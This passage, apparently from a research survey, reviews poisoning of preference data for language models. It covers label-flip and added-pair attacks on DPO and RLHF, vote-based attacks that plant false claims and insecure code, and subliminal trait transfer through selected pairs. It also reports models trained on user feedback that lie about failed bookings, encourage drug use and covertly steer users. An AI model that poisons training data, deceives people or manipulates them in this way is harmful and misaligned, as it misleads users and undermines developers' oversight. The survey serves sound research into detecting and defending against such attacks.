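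Still, these rates are far below the 92.8 per cent that Sanderson and colleagues reached with 1.5 per cent of pairs. Their attack used a fixed phrase instead of a subject, and required the model to answer a question it would normally refuse, which it could probably do already. So even if DPO is easy to poison for one behaviour, it may not be for others.

The helpfulness scores are meant to show why a developer might accept the poisoned data. As with the tampering policy, the usual measure of quality improved along with the unwanted trait. But the experiment compared each model with itself before any DPO, and 90% of the pairs were ordinary, so clean data might have raised the scores as much or more.

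### How many labels an attacker needs

An experiment can show that a given amount of poisoned data was enough for one attack, but a cleverer attacker might need less. Three theoretical papers try to bound the minimum amount. None of them proves that an attacker would need to add many pairs but reverse only a few labels, although their results suggest this at first sight.

All three analyse simplified models in which the features of an answer are mostly fixed and training only adjusts the weight given to each one. *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (Nika, Nöther and colleagues, 2025) considers an attacker who can add pairs to an honest dataset but can't change the pairs already in it. This attacker knows the whole training set-up and can write pairs of answers whose features differ in any way they like.

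To make RLHF learn a target set of reward weights $\omega$, it is enough in one version of their result to add

$$k_{\text{add}} = \left\lceil \frac{\big|\,\omega^{\top}\nabla \ell(\omega)\,\big|}{\xi} \right\rceil, \qquad \xi = \max_x \frac{x}{1+e^x} \approx 0.278$$

Here $\ell$ is the reward model's loss on the honest data, including a small penalty on large weights, and $\nabla\ell(\omega)$ is its gradient at the attacker's target weights. The gradient measures how strongly training on the honest data would move the weights away from the target. The constant $\xi$ is the most that one added pair can offset this gradient. If the honest data already leads to the target, the gradient is zero and the attacker doesn't need to add any pairs.

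The pull is a sum over the honest pairs, so it usually grows with the dataset. Another bound in the paper shows that an attacker needs at most about seven added pairs for every honest pair, for single questions and answers with target weights of length 1 and a negligible penalty on large weights. A real attacker might need far fewer.

Nika and colleagues also prove a lower limit, for DPO:

$$k_{\text{add}} \;\ge\; 2\left\lceil \frac{\lambda}{2\xi}\big(\|\theta^\dagger-\theta_{\text{ref}}\| - \sqrt{\varepsilon}\big)^2 \right\rceil - n$$

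The target policy has weights $\theta^\dagger$ and the starting policy has weights $\theta_{\text{ref}}$. There are $n$ honest pairs, $\lambda$ is the weight on a penalty for moving away from the start, and $\varepsilon$ is the error the attacker will accept. The bound subtracts $n$, so it gets weaker as the honest dataset grows. With $\lambda = 1$, a distance of 10 and almost no permitted error, it is $360 - n$, which is useless for datasets of 360 pairs or more. The researchers point out that the bound is informative only if the target is far away or the dataset is small.

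*Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) is the main source on reversed labels. "Offline" means that the developer collects the preference data once, before training. The paper considers an attacker who can reverse any label but can't add or rewrite anything.

They first work out what one reversal does. Let $v$ be the difference in features between a pair's chosen and rejected answers, and let $z$ be the model's current lead for the chosen answer. The pair contributes $-\beta\,\sigma(-z)\,v$ to the gradient of the DPO loss. After a reversal it contributes $+\beta\,\sigma(z)\,v$. Since $\sigma(z)+\sigma(-z)=1$, the change is always $\beta v$, whatever the model has learned so far. If no answer's feature vector is longer than 1, then $v$ is no longer than 2, and one reversal can shift the gradient by at most $2\beta$. The attacker has to cancel the whole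 pull of the honest data at the target, so

$$k_{\text{flip}} \;\ge\; \frac{\|\nabla L(\theta^\dagger)\|}{2\beta}$$

where $L$ is the DPO loss on the honest data. This is a minimum, and the true number can be much higher. If the reversals all push in the same direction, ten might be enough for a job that would take at least a hundred if they pushed in unrelated directions. For some targets, no set of reversals works at all.

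Both results therefore depend largely on how strongly the honest data opposes the target. Since $L$ is also a sum over pairs, the minimum number of reversals usually grows with the dataset too. But one result gives a number of added pairs that is certainly enough, while the other gives a number of reversals below which an attack must fail, so comparing them doesn't show which attack needs fewer pairs. Yang and colleagues say the earlier work shows that an attacker needs to add many pairs, in proportion to the original dataset, but its bounds don't establish that much.

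Their experiments don't settle the question either. They used real comparisons from the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, but trained only a simple model on fixed features, which doesn't generate text. In each trial, the researchers reversed 7 of 50 labels or 10 of 401, defined the target by the effect of those reversals, and tested whether their algorithms could find the reversed labels. The algorithms often could, but a small number of reversals was bound to be enough because each target had been built that way. A target that an attacker wanted might need many more.

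### Why reversing labels is usually cheaper

Simple arithmetic still gives a good reason to expect that fewer reversals than additions are needed for the same effect. Take a reward model whose only input is whether an answer has a certain trait, like the keyword-only model considered earlier. Suppose the honest data contains 1,000 mixed pairs, and the answer with the trait wins 400 of them. The extra score for the trait depends only on its share of wins in these pairs.

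| Share of wins the attacker wants | Extra score for the trait | Labels to reverse | Pairs to add |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 200 | 500 |
| 75% | 1.10 | 350 | 1,400 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 500 | 5,000 |

Reversing a label replaces an honest label with a dishonest one, while adding a dishonest pair leaves every honest label in place. To make dishonest labels a share $s$ of the dataset, an attacker therefore has to add $1/(1-s)$ times as many pairs as they would have to reverse, and this ratio becomes very large as $s$ approaches 1. Under either method, the number of changes needed doubles if the honest dataset doubles.

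An attacker can often reproduce the effect of an existing attack with fewer label reversals. Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, study how few are needed. A reward model with fixed features depends on the labels only through weighted sums of them, one for each feature, so many different sets of labels produce the same reward model. For example, if two pairs have identical features, reversing one in favour of a trait and the other against it has no effect, so the attacker can leave both alone.

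Kusaka and colleagues derive upper and lower bounds on the minimum number of label reversals needed for an equivalent attack, and their method significantly reduced the number of reversals in experiments. The reduction was largest when the dataset was large compared with the number of features. The theory assumes that the attacker can change the probability of a label by any fraction, which is only roughly true when each pair has only one or a few labels. Similarly, in some of Yang and colleagues' tests, an algorithm picked many of the wrong labels and still produced nearly the same policy.

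The examples above require hundreds of changes per thousand pairs, but poisoning 1 or 2 per cent of the data can be enough for a backdoor. This is probably because the only honest pairs that matter are those that contradict the poisoned ones. There are many such pairs when the trait is one that ordinary answers often have, such as length or agreement with the user. When the behaviour depends on a rare trigger, hardly any honest pairs contain the trigger, so hardly any directly oppose the attack.

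Training on ordinary prompts still opposes the triggered behaviour indirectly, because it also changes how the model responds to triggered prompts. This effect must have been considerable in the experiments of Sanderson and colleagues, where clean preference data removed a behaviour planted in fine-tuning. The theoretical results for fixed features account for such effects only to the extent that triggered and ordinary prompts share features. In a real network the features change during training, and Yang and colleagues show that the effect of a reversal then depends on the model's current weights.

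Theory and experiment also seem to disagree about DPO. Nika and colleagues prove that DPO becomes less susceptible relative to RLHF as the target moves further from the starting policy, whereas Pathmanathan and colleagues found DPO easier to poison than PPO. But the theorem compares a lower bound for DPO with an upper bound for RLHF, and the lower bound is trivial when the honest dataset is large. The theorem therefore gives no prediction for datasets like HH-RLHF unless the target is extremely distant. It also assumes that RLHF finds the best possible policy for the corrupted reward. In practice, PPO must first discover the rewarded behaviour, and many attacks seem to fail at that step.

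In *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) design versions of DPO that limit the damage from reversed labels. Their designs use the same property of those labels that helps an attacker.

### From public datasets to commercial models

These experiments used public datasets and fairly small open models, and the researchers added the poisoned data themselves. The results show that an attack can work once the data is in the training set. They don't measure how likely an attacker is to get it there, which depends on how developers buy, check and combine their data. Developers publish little about those practices.

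It isn't obvious whether a single contractor could poison enough preference data to corrupt a model. If OpenAI's 40 or so InstructGPT contractors had shared the work equally, each would have labelled about 2.5 per cent of the comparisons. That is more than the 1.5 to 2 per cent that made DPO models answer harmful questions, but less than the 4 or 5 per cent that early attacks on PPO needed. The DPO attacks also put a trigger in the prompts, which someone who only ranks answers can't do. A contractor who reversed every label would also disagree with colleagues far more than usual, and a developer who had several people label the same pairs might notice. None of the attacks described here was tested against the checks of a working data supplier.

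A dishonest supplier, or someone who publishes a free dataset, can write prompts as well as labels, but must persuade a developer to use the data. Wu and colleagues treat a better benchmark score as a reason to adopt it, but acknowledge that adoption may also depend on the provider's reputation, the cost and the developer's own policies. They did not test whether any developer would adopt the poisoned data.

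It is also unclear whether the percentages would hold for a much larger dataset. If an attack needs a fixed share of the pairs, a developer with a million comparisons is hard to attack, because 1 per cent is 10,000 pairs. If it needs a fixed number, as it might when unpoisoned data seldom contains the trigger, a larger dataset offers little protection. The main preference-tuning experiments here changed the share of poisoned data but kept the dataset the same size, so they can't show whether the share or the number matters.

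Commercial training also has more stages than most of these experiments. Clean DPO between fine-tuning and PPO suppressed one planted behaviour, so later stages may remove some poison, but training on many datasets also gives attackers more places to add it. Some stages have no preference labels to corrupt, which is why Sanderson and colleagues left out reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers, as in mathematics.

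## Experiments with feedback from ordinary users

When a developer trains a chatbot on its users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, each user chooses the prompt and the vote, but the model writes the answer. A user can therefore reward only answers that the model gives, whereas a dishonest data supplier can also write the answers.

That restriction makes votes look safer than purchased data. Votes also cost a company nothing, and training on them should keep users satisfied, as Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*.

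A vote usually concerns a single answer, so it doesn't form a preference pair, and DPO can't use it directly. The two training experiments described here mainly used KTO (Kahneman–Tversky optimisation), which works with single votes. It minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{KTO}}(\phi) = \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[1-\sigma\big(f\,[\,s_\phi(x,y) - z(x)\,]\big)\Big]$$

Here $f$ is $+1$ for a thumbs-up and $-1$ for a thumbs-down. The score $s_\phi$, also used in DPO, rises as the policy becomes more likely to give answer $y$. The baseline $z(x)$ is β times the KL divergence between the policy and its starting point on prompt $x$. Training makes upvoted answers more likely and downvoted ones less likely.

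### An attack through votes

In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tested whether one user could change a model's behaviour for everybody with only prompts and votes. Because a model's answers vary randomly, the attacker can write a prompt that sometimes produces an unwanted answer and sometimes an ordinary one, then vote for the unwanted one.

Under weak optimisation, votes have the most effect on a yes/no trait when the unwanted answer appears about half the time. The prompts came fairly close to that. GPT-5, which Hillel and colleagues did not train, gave the unwanted answer 43 per cent of the time, Qwen2.5 7B 47 per cent and Zephyr 7B, another small open model, 68 per cent.

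An attacker can plant a false claim by putting it in the prompt and having the model repeat it, so the fact that the model writes the answers offers little protection. It is harder to make the training carry over from that strange prompt to the plain question another user would ask.

The main experiments trained Zephyr on 2,000 examples, of which 10 per cent were poisoned and the rest came from UltraFeedback. The researchers simulated the attacker's votes rather than attacking a live product. They tried to make the model produce three things: claims about an invented African animal called a wag, false financial news such as a sudden 9 per cent fall in the S&P 500, and code that skips a security check when it contacts a website.

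To find an upper limit, they first gave themselves a data supplier's access and put plain questions with false answers, marked as good, straight into the training set. The model then chose the false claim in 97 per cent of multiple-choice questions and gave it in 93 per cent of answers to open questions. An ordinary user couldn't do this. With votes alone, the results were much weaker:

| Planted behaviour | Multiple choice (two options) | Open questions |
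|---|---|---|
| Invented animal | rose from 5% to 51%, or to 65% with the plain question added to the attack prompt | no effect |
| False financial news | rose from 34% to 81% | no effect |
| Insecure code | rose to 53% | 60% |

People rarely ask a chatbot to choose between two prepared statements, so the last column matters most. For both kinds of false claim, the model went back to its usual answers on open questions, even when 2,000 of the 5,000 examples were poisoned. In a preliminary run with 5,000 poisoned examples out of 10,000, it gave poisoned answers 16 per cent of the time, but an attacker is unlikely to supply half of a company's votes.

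The gap between the two columns may partly reflect differences in training. For the open questions, the researchers used one fifth the learning rate and three passes through the data instead of one, to keep the model from collapsing.

Insecure code was the exception. Hillel and colleagues suggest that votes can more easily shift a model between things it already knows how to do than teach it something that contradicts its knowledge. Code without the security check also runs normally, so a user might not notice the change. A general test of ability would not reveal the attack either, since the models' scores on one such test barely moved.

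The experiments with poisoned preference pairs did not show whether an attack needs a certain share of the data or a certain number of examples. Hillel and colleagues varied both for the financial news and found that the number mattered more. With 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false headline 73 per cent of the time. They think this is because ordinary votes mostly concern unrelated subjects and so don't cancel the poisoned ones. But the figure comes from multiple-choice questions, where false claims were easiest to plant, and 10,000 examples is very few for a popular chatbot.

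The attack was also much weaker with DPO. The model chose the false claim about the animal in about 11 per cent of multiple-choice questions and gave it in 5 per cent of open answers. With KTO, it chose the false claim in 51 or 65 per cent of the same kind of multiple-choice question. Hillel and colleagues call the effects of the two methods comparable, but with a gap this large, their evidence that the training method hardly matters is weak.

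### Votes from users who mean no harm

A year earlier, Williams and colleagues had shown that a model can learn harmful behaviour from votes without any attacker. They started from Llama 3 8B Instruct, which already had safety training, and used other language models to play the users. In each round, the simulated users talked to the latest version of the model, and the researchers used KTO to train the next version on the conversations these users had rated especially well or badly.

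The conversations covered four situations:

- a user tells a therapy chatbot about a temptation, such as drug use, and wants encouragement
- a user asks for a booking, which fails because of an error that only the chatbot can see
- a user asks whether to try something harmful for the first time
- a user asks a political question that reveals their own opinion.

In each situation, the simulated users rated some kind of bad answer more highly. Within a few rounds, the model was encouraging drug use and telling users that failed bookings had gone through. It also left out the dangers of harmful choices and agreed with extreme political views. Similar behaviour appeared in Google's Gemma 2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters.

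Not every user of a therapy chatbot would realistically reward such encouragement, so Williams and colleagues divided the users into two groups. Most were independent and gave sensible ratings, while the rest were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot and rewarded encouragement. Even when only 2 per cent of users belonged to the second group, the model learned to encourage their harmful habits while giving everyone else sound advice. The effect showed little sign of weakening as the share of susceptible users fell.

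The theory of the ideally tuned policy predicts this result because it treats each prompt separately, and the prompts in this experiment included a description of the user. Approval from susceptible users therefore favoured harmful answers to users like them, while everyone else's disapproval applied to different prompts. If the model had been unable to tell the two groups apart, the majority's disapproval would presumably have outweighed the minority's approval. The descriptions made the groups easy to tell apart because they implied who was gullible, but the result also held when the descriptions did not imply this.

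Paid annotators are harder to exploit in this way because the model usually has no information about who will judge its answer. Williams and colleagues note an exception for annotators who hold their own conversations with the model, since those conversations reveal something about them.

They tried two kinds of safeguard. One was to mix ordinary safety data into every round of training. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when safety data made up as much as 75 per cent of the total, but it improved the model's scores on public tests of sycophancy and toxicity, so the model looked safer than it was. Those tests were also poor at detecting the harmful behaviour. When 2 per cent of users were susceptible, the model scored no differently after training than before.

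The other safeguard was a second AI model, GPT-4o-mini, which vetoed harmful conversations before training. The researchers tried giving it a general instruction, a written set of principles, or a five-point scale of harm. They also tried using vetoed conversations as bad examples instead of discarding them. These vetoes often helped, but no version was clearly the best. In the therapy and political conversations, GPT-4o-mini removed much of the bad behaviour from the training data, but the model being trained could still learn it from borderline cases that passed. In the booking conversations, a veto stopped the trained model from lying about the booking. It learned instead to talk users out of their trips, for example by warning them about the weather, and GPT-4o-mini often let this through.

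All these experiments used simulated users. Williams and colleagues say that repeatedly releasing such models to real people would be expensive and might be unethical. They cite a study by Wen and colleagues from the same year, in which RLHF led models to mislead human evaluators on factual and programming questions. Since then, several experiments with people have tested the simulation's assumption that people will give good ratings to a model that misleads them.

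### Whether people notice steering

Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, reported a randomised experiment with 233 people. *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) published the paper in September 2026 as *Human preferences are susceptible to covertly misaligned AI advice*. Participants rated four options in each of three imaginary situations, talked to an AI adviser, and rated the options again. Some had financial choices, such as which fitness tracker to buy, and others had emotional ones, such as how to handle a fight with a close friend. One option was best, and the other three were worse in recognisable ways. For example, one might be a product that doesn't exist.

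A third of the advisers were neutral, a third had a hidden aim, and a third had both a hidden aim and a list of established manipulation tactics. *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026), Nonalgorithmic's account of the published version, reports that the prompt set this aim by offering the adviser 100 points if the user ended up with a particular bad option, 50 for another bad option and none for the best one.

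The hidden aim raised the odds of preferring the inferior option by roughly five to eight times. Its share rose by up to 38 percentage points in the financial situations and 20 in the emotional ones. Adding the tactics did not reliably increase the effect. These were the reactions to the advisers, combining the ratings from Nonalgorithmic's account with the preprint's figures for suspicion:

| Adviser | Called it helpful: financial | Called it helpful: emotional | Mentioned signs of a hidden motive: financial | Mentioned signs of a hidden motive: emotional |
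|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 97.5% | 87.2% | 0% | 2.5% |
| Hidden aim | 86.8% | 86.5% | 13.2% | 8.1% |
| Hidden aim and tactics | 78.9% | 75.6% | 28.9% | 9.7% |

Nobody asked participants about ulterior motives, so more of them may have been suspicious than the last two columns show. Even so, most people who received bad advice were satisfied with it.

If these ratings were votes used for training, optimisation would discourage steering to some extent in the financial situations, where the neutral adviser got the highest share of thumbs-ups. It would hardly discourage steering in the emotional situations, where the neutral adviser and the one with only a hidden aim were practically tied. The adviser with a list of tactics did worst in both, so votes like these would favour quiet steering over the more obvious kind, much as the veto did in the booking experiment. However, each group had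 only about 40 people, so the gap of nearly 11 points between the first two advisers in the financial column amounts to about four people. The choices were also hypothetical.

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans talk to a language model about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. The model argued either for or against the theory, and its instructions allowed it to lie. People who heard the case for the conspiracy rated the model as more informative and collaborative than those who heard the case against. Using those ratings as a reward in training would favour the misleading answers.

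Expertise may not help much. In *Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence*, Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues (2026) asked 225 physicians to make decisions about cases in their own field with an AI assistant that secretly steered them towards either correct or harmful choices. Each physician used both versions. The rate of harmful decisions was 2 per cent with the honest assistant and 49 per cent with the adversarial one. Of the 190 physicians who made a harmful decision with the adversarial assistant, 141 reported nothing unusual about it, and only two physicians suspected systematic steering.

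A model can also influence people's judgement when no answer is clearly wrong. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin gave 50 data analysts an AI agent. At each of four points in an analysis, the agent favoured one of two defensible methods, chosen at random. The analysts followed the agent 86 per cent of the time. When they explained their choices, 77 per cent repeated its arguments, but only 15 per cent mentioned the agent. If people judge a model's work after it has persuaded them in this way, their labels will partly reflect the model's leanings, which would be another route to alignment tampering.

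None of these experiments trained a model on the participants' ratings. Williams and colleagues did train models on feedback, but only from simulated users.

### How companies use votes

How a company handles votes determines whether an attack like that of Hillel and colleagues would work on a commercial product, such as the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025. A company might limit how many votes it accepts from one account, discard prompts that look contrived, or give votes little weight compared with other rewards. Hillel and colleagues say that they contacted major providers about the attack, and that commercial systems may have safeguards that outsiders can't evaluate.

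OpenAI used at most 200 prompts per account for InstructGPT, a limit that would have let one user supply as many examples as Hillel and colleagues poisoned in their standard experiment. But contractors labelled those prompts, so the limit doesn't show how OpenAI treats users' votes today. The researchers also trained on votes directly in the attack experiments, whereas a company can combine votes with other reward signals, as OpenAI did for GPT-4o. Without knowing the weight on each signal, outsiders can't calculate the risk for a commercial chatbot from the success rates in those experiments.

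## Experiments with preference data that looks harmless

Counting words would have revealed the bias in the main tampering experiment, because the chosen answers mentioned AI far more often than the rejected ones. But preference data can also pass on a trait that even a careful reader would not find in any single pair.

Research on harmless-looking preference data began with subliminal learning, in which a student model picks up a trait from a teacher model by training on seemingly unrelated text. In the best-known example, a teacher instructed to love owls writes lists of numbers, and a student trained on those lists becomes more likely to name the owl as its favourite animal. According to Anthropic's account of the original experiments, the effect did not reliably pass between models with different starting points. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o were an exception, probably because OpenAI had trained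 both from the same earlier version. The number lists therefore seemed to contain patterns that only closely related models would pick up.

### Choosing which pairs to keep

In *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026) produced a similar effect with ordinary preference pairs. They left the prompts, answers and labels as they were, and only chose which pairs to train on.

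Their method, logit-linear selection, starts with a system prompt, an instruction that comes before the conversation and applies to all of it. The system prompt $s$ describes the trait, for example by telling the model that it loves owls. For each pair, a selector model calculates how much this instruction increases its preference for the chosen answer:

$$w = \log\frac{p(y_w\mid x,s)}{p(y_l\mid x,s)} \;-\; \log\frac{p(y_w\mid x)}{p(y_l\mid x)}$$

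As before, $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the chosen answer and $y_l$ the rejected one. If the chosen answer is 3 times as likely as the rejected one without the instruction and 3.3 times as likely with it, the score is about 0.1. The researchers adjust the scores for length, keep the highest-scoring pairs, and train a student on them with DPO. The student never receives the instruction.

Shetty (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data and the Theory Behind Them*, describes the main tests. The pairs came from Tulu 2.5, a public dataset for training helpful assistants. The selector was OLMo 2 7B, an open model, and the researchers kept the top tenth of the pairs. They tried three kinds of trait:

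| Instruction used for selection | Pairs removed | How they tested the student |
|---|---|---|
| love a certain animal and bring it up in everything | any that mentioned the animal | mentions of the animal in answers to ten general questions |
| reply only in a certain language | any not in English | answers in that language to ten general questions |
| be an evil ruler who wants to subordinate humanity | any directly related to the instruction | answers that an AI judge called misaligned |

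All three traits carried over to students. In one example, a student answering a question about personal budgeting warned of "the elephant in the bushes", meaning a large unexpected bill. In the misalignment example, a student was asked how it would handle challenges to its authority as ruler of a kingdom, and it recommended punishing dissent. That question invites role play, so the answer is weak evidence that the student would behave badly as an ordinary assistant.

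This attack would be hard to defend against because a dishonest supplier could publish a "curated" part of a well-known dataset in which every pair is genuine. Unlike in preference poisoning, defenders would have no false labels or planted answers to look for. However, the students trained only on the selected pairs, so these experiments don't show how much other preference data it would take to dilute the effect.

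### Why weak correlations add up

The explanation relies on a regularity in how language models assign probabilities. Imagine a huge table with a row for every system prompt and a column for every prompt and answer. Each cell contains the logarithm of the answer's probability. Earlier work by Golowich and colleagues found that such tables have a much simpler structure than their size suggests. To a good approximation, each system prompt and each answer can have its own list of about 10,000 numbers, and multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results gives the value in the cell:

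$$\log p(y\mid x,s) \approx \langle \phi(s),\, \psi(x,y)\rangle$$

The list for the system prompt, $\phi(s)$, and the list for the answer, $\psi(x,y)$, are vectors, so each has a direction. Adding an instruction to love owls moves the model in a certain direction, and the selection score measures how far the difference between the chosen and rejected answers points the same way.

Most pairs have almost nothing to do with owls, but their scores are rarely exactly zero. In a simplified case, keeping only the pairs that lean slightly towards owls gives a sum that leans towards them much more strongly than any single pair does. Suppose each pair is a vector of length 1 in 10,000 dimensions and leans towards owls by 0.01, which is about as much as a random vector would lean in any direction. The angle between one pair and the owl direction is then 89.4 degrees, and 90 degrees would mean no connection.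 If the pairs are otherwise random, adding up 10,000 of them gives a total of 100 in the owl direction but only about 1 in each of the other 9,999, where they mostly cancel out. The angle between the sum and the owl direction is 45 degrees.

Real pairs also share other patterns, such as a preference for better answers, and the student learns those too. Aden-Ali and colleagues argue that preference data still suits the method better than ordinary example answers, because the differences between chosen and rejected answers point in more varied directions than example answers, which tend to point towards the same intended behaviour.

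In *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, their notes on a lecture by Shetty, Syla and Li (2026) link this geometry to training by further assuming that fine-tuning leaves the answers' vectors nearly unchanged and mainly shifts the model's default vector, the one it has without a system prompt. Under this assumption, training on owl-leaning pairs moves the default towards where the instruction would have put it. They point out that training strengthens a tendency the model already had, and that nobody is encrypting a message in the data.

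A theorem also shows that if the selector closely resembles the student's starting model and the approximation holds, DPO on the selected pairs changes the student's preferences in a way that correlates with the effect of the instruction. The theorem guarantees some fixed amount of correlation, but doesn't predict how often the student will mention owls. It also doesn't cover a student that differs from the selector. In that case, the argument works only if different models have roughly the same vectors for the same answers.

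### Transfer between models

If that is true, pairs selected with one model should also work on others. *Subliminal Effects in Your Data* reports in its abstract that they do, across models with different architectures. Stanford's 2026 slides on the paper, titled *Subliminal Effects*, list tests on other student models for the animal and evil-ruler traits, but the language test used OLMo 2 7B as both selector and student.

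A separate team, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), provides stronger evidence in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*. They used a much smaller selector, OLMo 2 1B, to choose 25,000 of 740,000 Tulu 2.5 pairs. They made one selection for sycophancy and another for wanting to harm humans, then trained the selector and four other models (Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B, Qwen2.5 7B and Rnj-1) on each. DPO on the selected pairs increased the intended trait compared with both the original model and training on random pairs. This differs importantly from the first number-list experiments because an attacker would not need access to the model that the data will train.

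Even the limit on number lists may have been too strict. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) studied models without any instruction training and found that likings could pass between models that differed in size, architecture and initial training data. It also found that how strongly a teacher expresses a liking only partly predicts how much of it the teacher passes on. The traits it tested were likings for animals, with a small study of trees and colours. Most experiments in this area have used similarly simple likings or short persona descriptions.

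### Sycophancy from neutral-looking pairs

Logit-linear selection doesn't work on every dataset. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues reproduced the effect on Tulu 2.5. On part of the preference data for OLMo 3, choosing the 25,000 pairs that leaned most towards sycophancy raised students' sycophancy by less than 3 percentage points compared with choosing pairs at random. With OLMo 3's own training settings, the selection made no difference.

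They think this is because the sycophancy was already spread through the whole dataset. In these pairs, a large model, Qwen3-32B, wrote every chosen answer and a tiny one, Qwen3-0.6B, wrote every rejected answer. The large model was 22.5 times as likely to abandon a correct answer when a user objected. DPO on the full OLMo 3 preference data, which includes these pairs, raised the rate at which the student did this from 12 to 32 per cent. With these pairs alone, the rate reached 35 per cent, and with their labels reversed it fell to 0.6 per cent.

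Judging by their text, the preference pairs discouraged the behaviour that the student learned. An AI grader found agreement with the user's position in 5.9 per cent of chosen answers and 6.4 per cent of rejected ones. When only one answer in a pair endorsed a false claim by the user, it was the chosen answer 10.6 per cent of the time.

A likely explanation is that the labels taught the student to write more like the large model and less like the small one, even in ways unrelated to the prompts. Blank and colleagues trained 15 students on answers from different pairs of models, and the ratio between the two models' sycophancy rates accounted for about three quarters of the variation in the students' rates. Larger models tend to give better answers and to be more sycophantic. This resembles the bias-quality correlation in alignment tampering, except that quality and the unwanted trait are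 correlated across models, and the trait need not appear in the answers at all.

The sycophancy was also hard to remove. Training on 75,000 randomly chosen pairs produced the full effect, so discarding over 70 per cent of the OLMo 3 preference data at random would not reduce the sycophancy. Of the hidden effects described here, this one is the closest to ordinary practice, because nobody had selected the data to cause it. The tests covered only student models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and only one form of sycophancy.

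### A judge's liking for cats

In these experiments, the hidden signal came from the choice of pairs or from the models that wrote the answers. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) tested whether a judge could also pass on a trait through its labels when a neutral model had written all the answers.

The student, Qwen2.5 7B, wrote five continuations of each list of numbers. The judge was another copy of the same model with an instruction to love cats, lions or pandas. For each continuation, the researchers calculated how much more likely the judge was to produce it with this instruction than with a neutral one. The continuation with the largest increase became the chosen answer, and the one with the smallest became the rejected answer. The researchers then trained one student on these labels and another on the labels reversed, using either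 supervised fine-tuning on the chosen answers or DPO on the pairs.

They then asked the students to pick a favourite from five animals, and calculated a preference score from the probability of each option. The table shows how much higher the judge's favourite scored in the normal student than in the reversed one. For the second round, each student wrote new number lists, which the judge labelled for further training.

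| Judge's favourite | Fine-tuning, round 1 | Fine-tuning, round 2 | DPO, round 1 | DPO, round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1.22 | 1.92 | 13.34 | 8.24 |
| Lion | 2.26 | 3.72 | 13.24 | 9.58 |
| Panda | 1.35 | 1.92 | 1.36 | 0.18 |

DPO passed on the preference for cats and lions far more strongly than fine-tuning did, but had little effect on the preference for pandas. Over successive rounds, the preferences strengthened under fine-tuning for all three animals, but under DPO the gap between the normal and reversed students shrank for all three. The paper's abstract mentions only the strengthening. In the second DPO round, the gap for cats narrowed because the reversed student moved back towards cats, even though the normal student's preference for them rose slightly.

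The judge picked the best and worst of five answers, which allows 20 outcomes, or over four bits per prompt. This gave it more influence than Magistrali and colleagues suggest when they describe the labels as a channel that carries a single bit per comparison. The label calculation also isolated the effect of the animal instruction, whereas a real judge's labels would mostly depend on quality.

A more realistic judge, which read two answers and picked the one it preferred, did not pass on its liking in the same way. If its labels had no effect, the normal student should favour the judge's animal more than the reversed student does on about half of the 50 questions. When the judge was only instructed to love the animal, the figures were 0 per cent for cats, 12 per cent for lions and 34 per cent for pandas. The result for cats is a consistent difference in the wrong direction, although Magistrali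 and colleagues interpret the findings as robustness to hidden signals. The questions were all rewordings of one another, so this difference may reflect a quirk of one pair of students. When the judge had acquired its liking through training, the figures were higher for lions (84 per cent) and pandas (62 per cent), but only 2 per cent for cats.

In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) removed one of these artificial features by using the judge's score as the reward without subtracting a neutral judge's. Small Llama and Qwen students wrote invented words or numbers, and GRPO, the group-comparison method from the biased-judge experiments, reinforced those to which the judge assigned the highest probability. Each student had a counterpart whose judge favoured a different animal. Of 48 combinations of student, judge, type of text and animals, two failed a check on the students'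 output, and 17 of the other 46 showed statistically reliable transfer.

The effects were small. Kim and Choi illustrate the scale with an effect that changes the relative likelihood of the two animals' names by about 7 per cent. In four of the Llama settings with reliable transfer, the share of sampled answers giving the judge's animal rose by less than 0.2 percentage points. They detected no transfer when the judge came from the other model family.

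They also identified part of what carried the signal. Judges of invented words favoured strings with letters from their animal's name, and judges of numbers leaned towards larger or smaller numbers depending on the animal. Judges told to hate the animal kept much of their preference for number size, and in three of six settings the student still moved towards the animal. The judges were therefore partly passing on an association with the animal's name, whether they liked the animal or not. Judges that liked rude, harsh or persuasive answers also passed on these dispositions to their students' answers, so the effect is not confined to animals.

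### Recovering the hidden trait

A developer who suspected a particular trait could write an instruction describing it and calculate selection scores for the dataset. It is harder to find a trait that nobody has thought of. Hu and colleagues developed SALVE (Search-Aided Latent Verbalization) to recover a description of the trait from the data.

If a teacher wrote the data under a hidden instruction, in theory that instruction makes the data more likely than any other instruction would. SALVE looks for an instruction that fits the data well, without changing the model's weights. It starts with a soft prompt, a set of adjustable vectors that replace the words of the system prompt, and tunes the vectors until the model predicts the data as well as possible. It then asks the model to repeat its system prompt, which turns the vectors into ordinary text. The model often gives a generic reply,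 so SALVE builds the text one sentence at a time, trying 64 candidates in each round and keeping the four that best fit a sample of the data.

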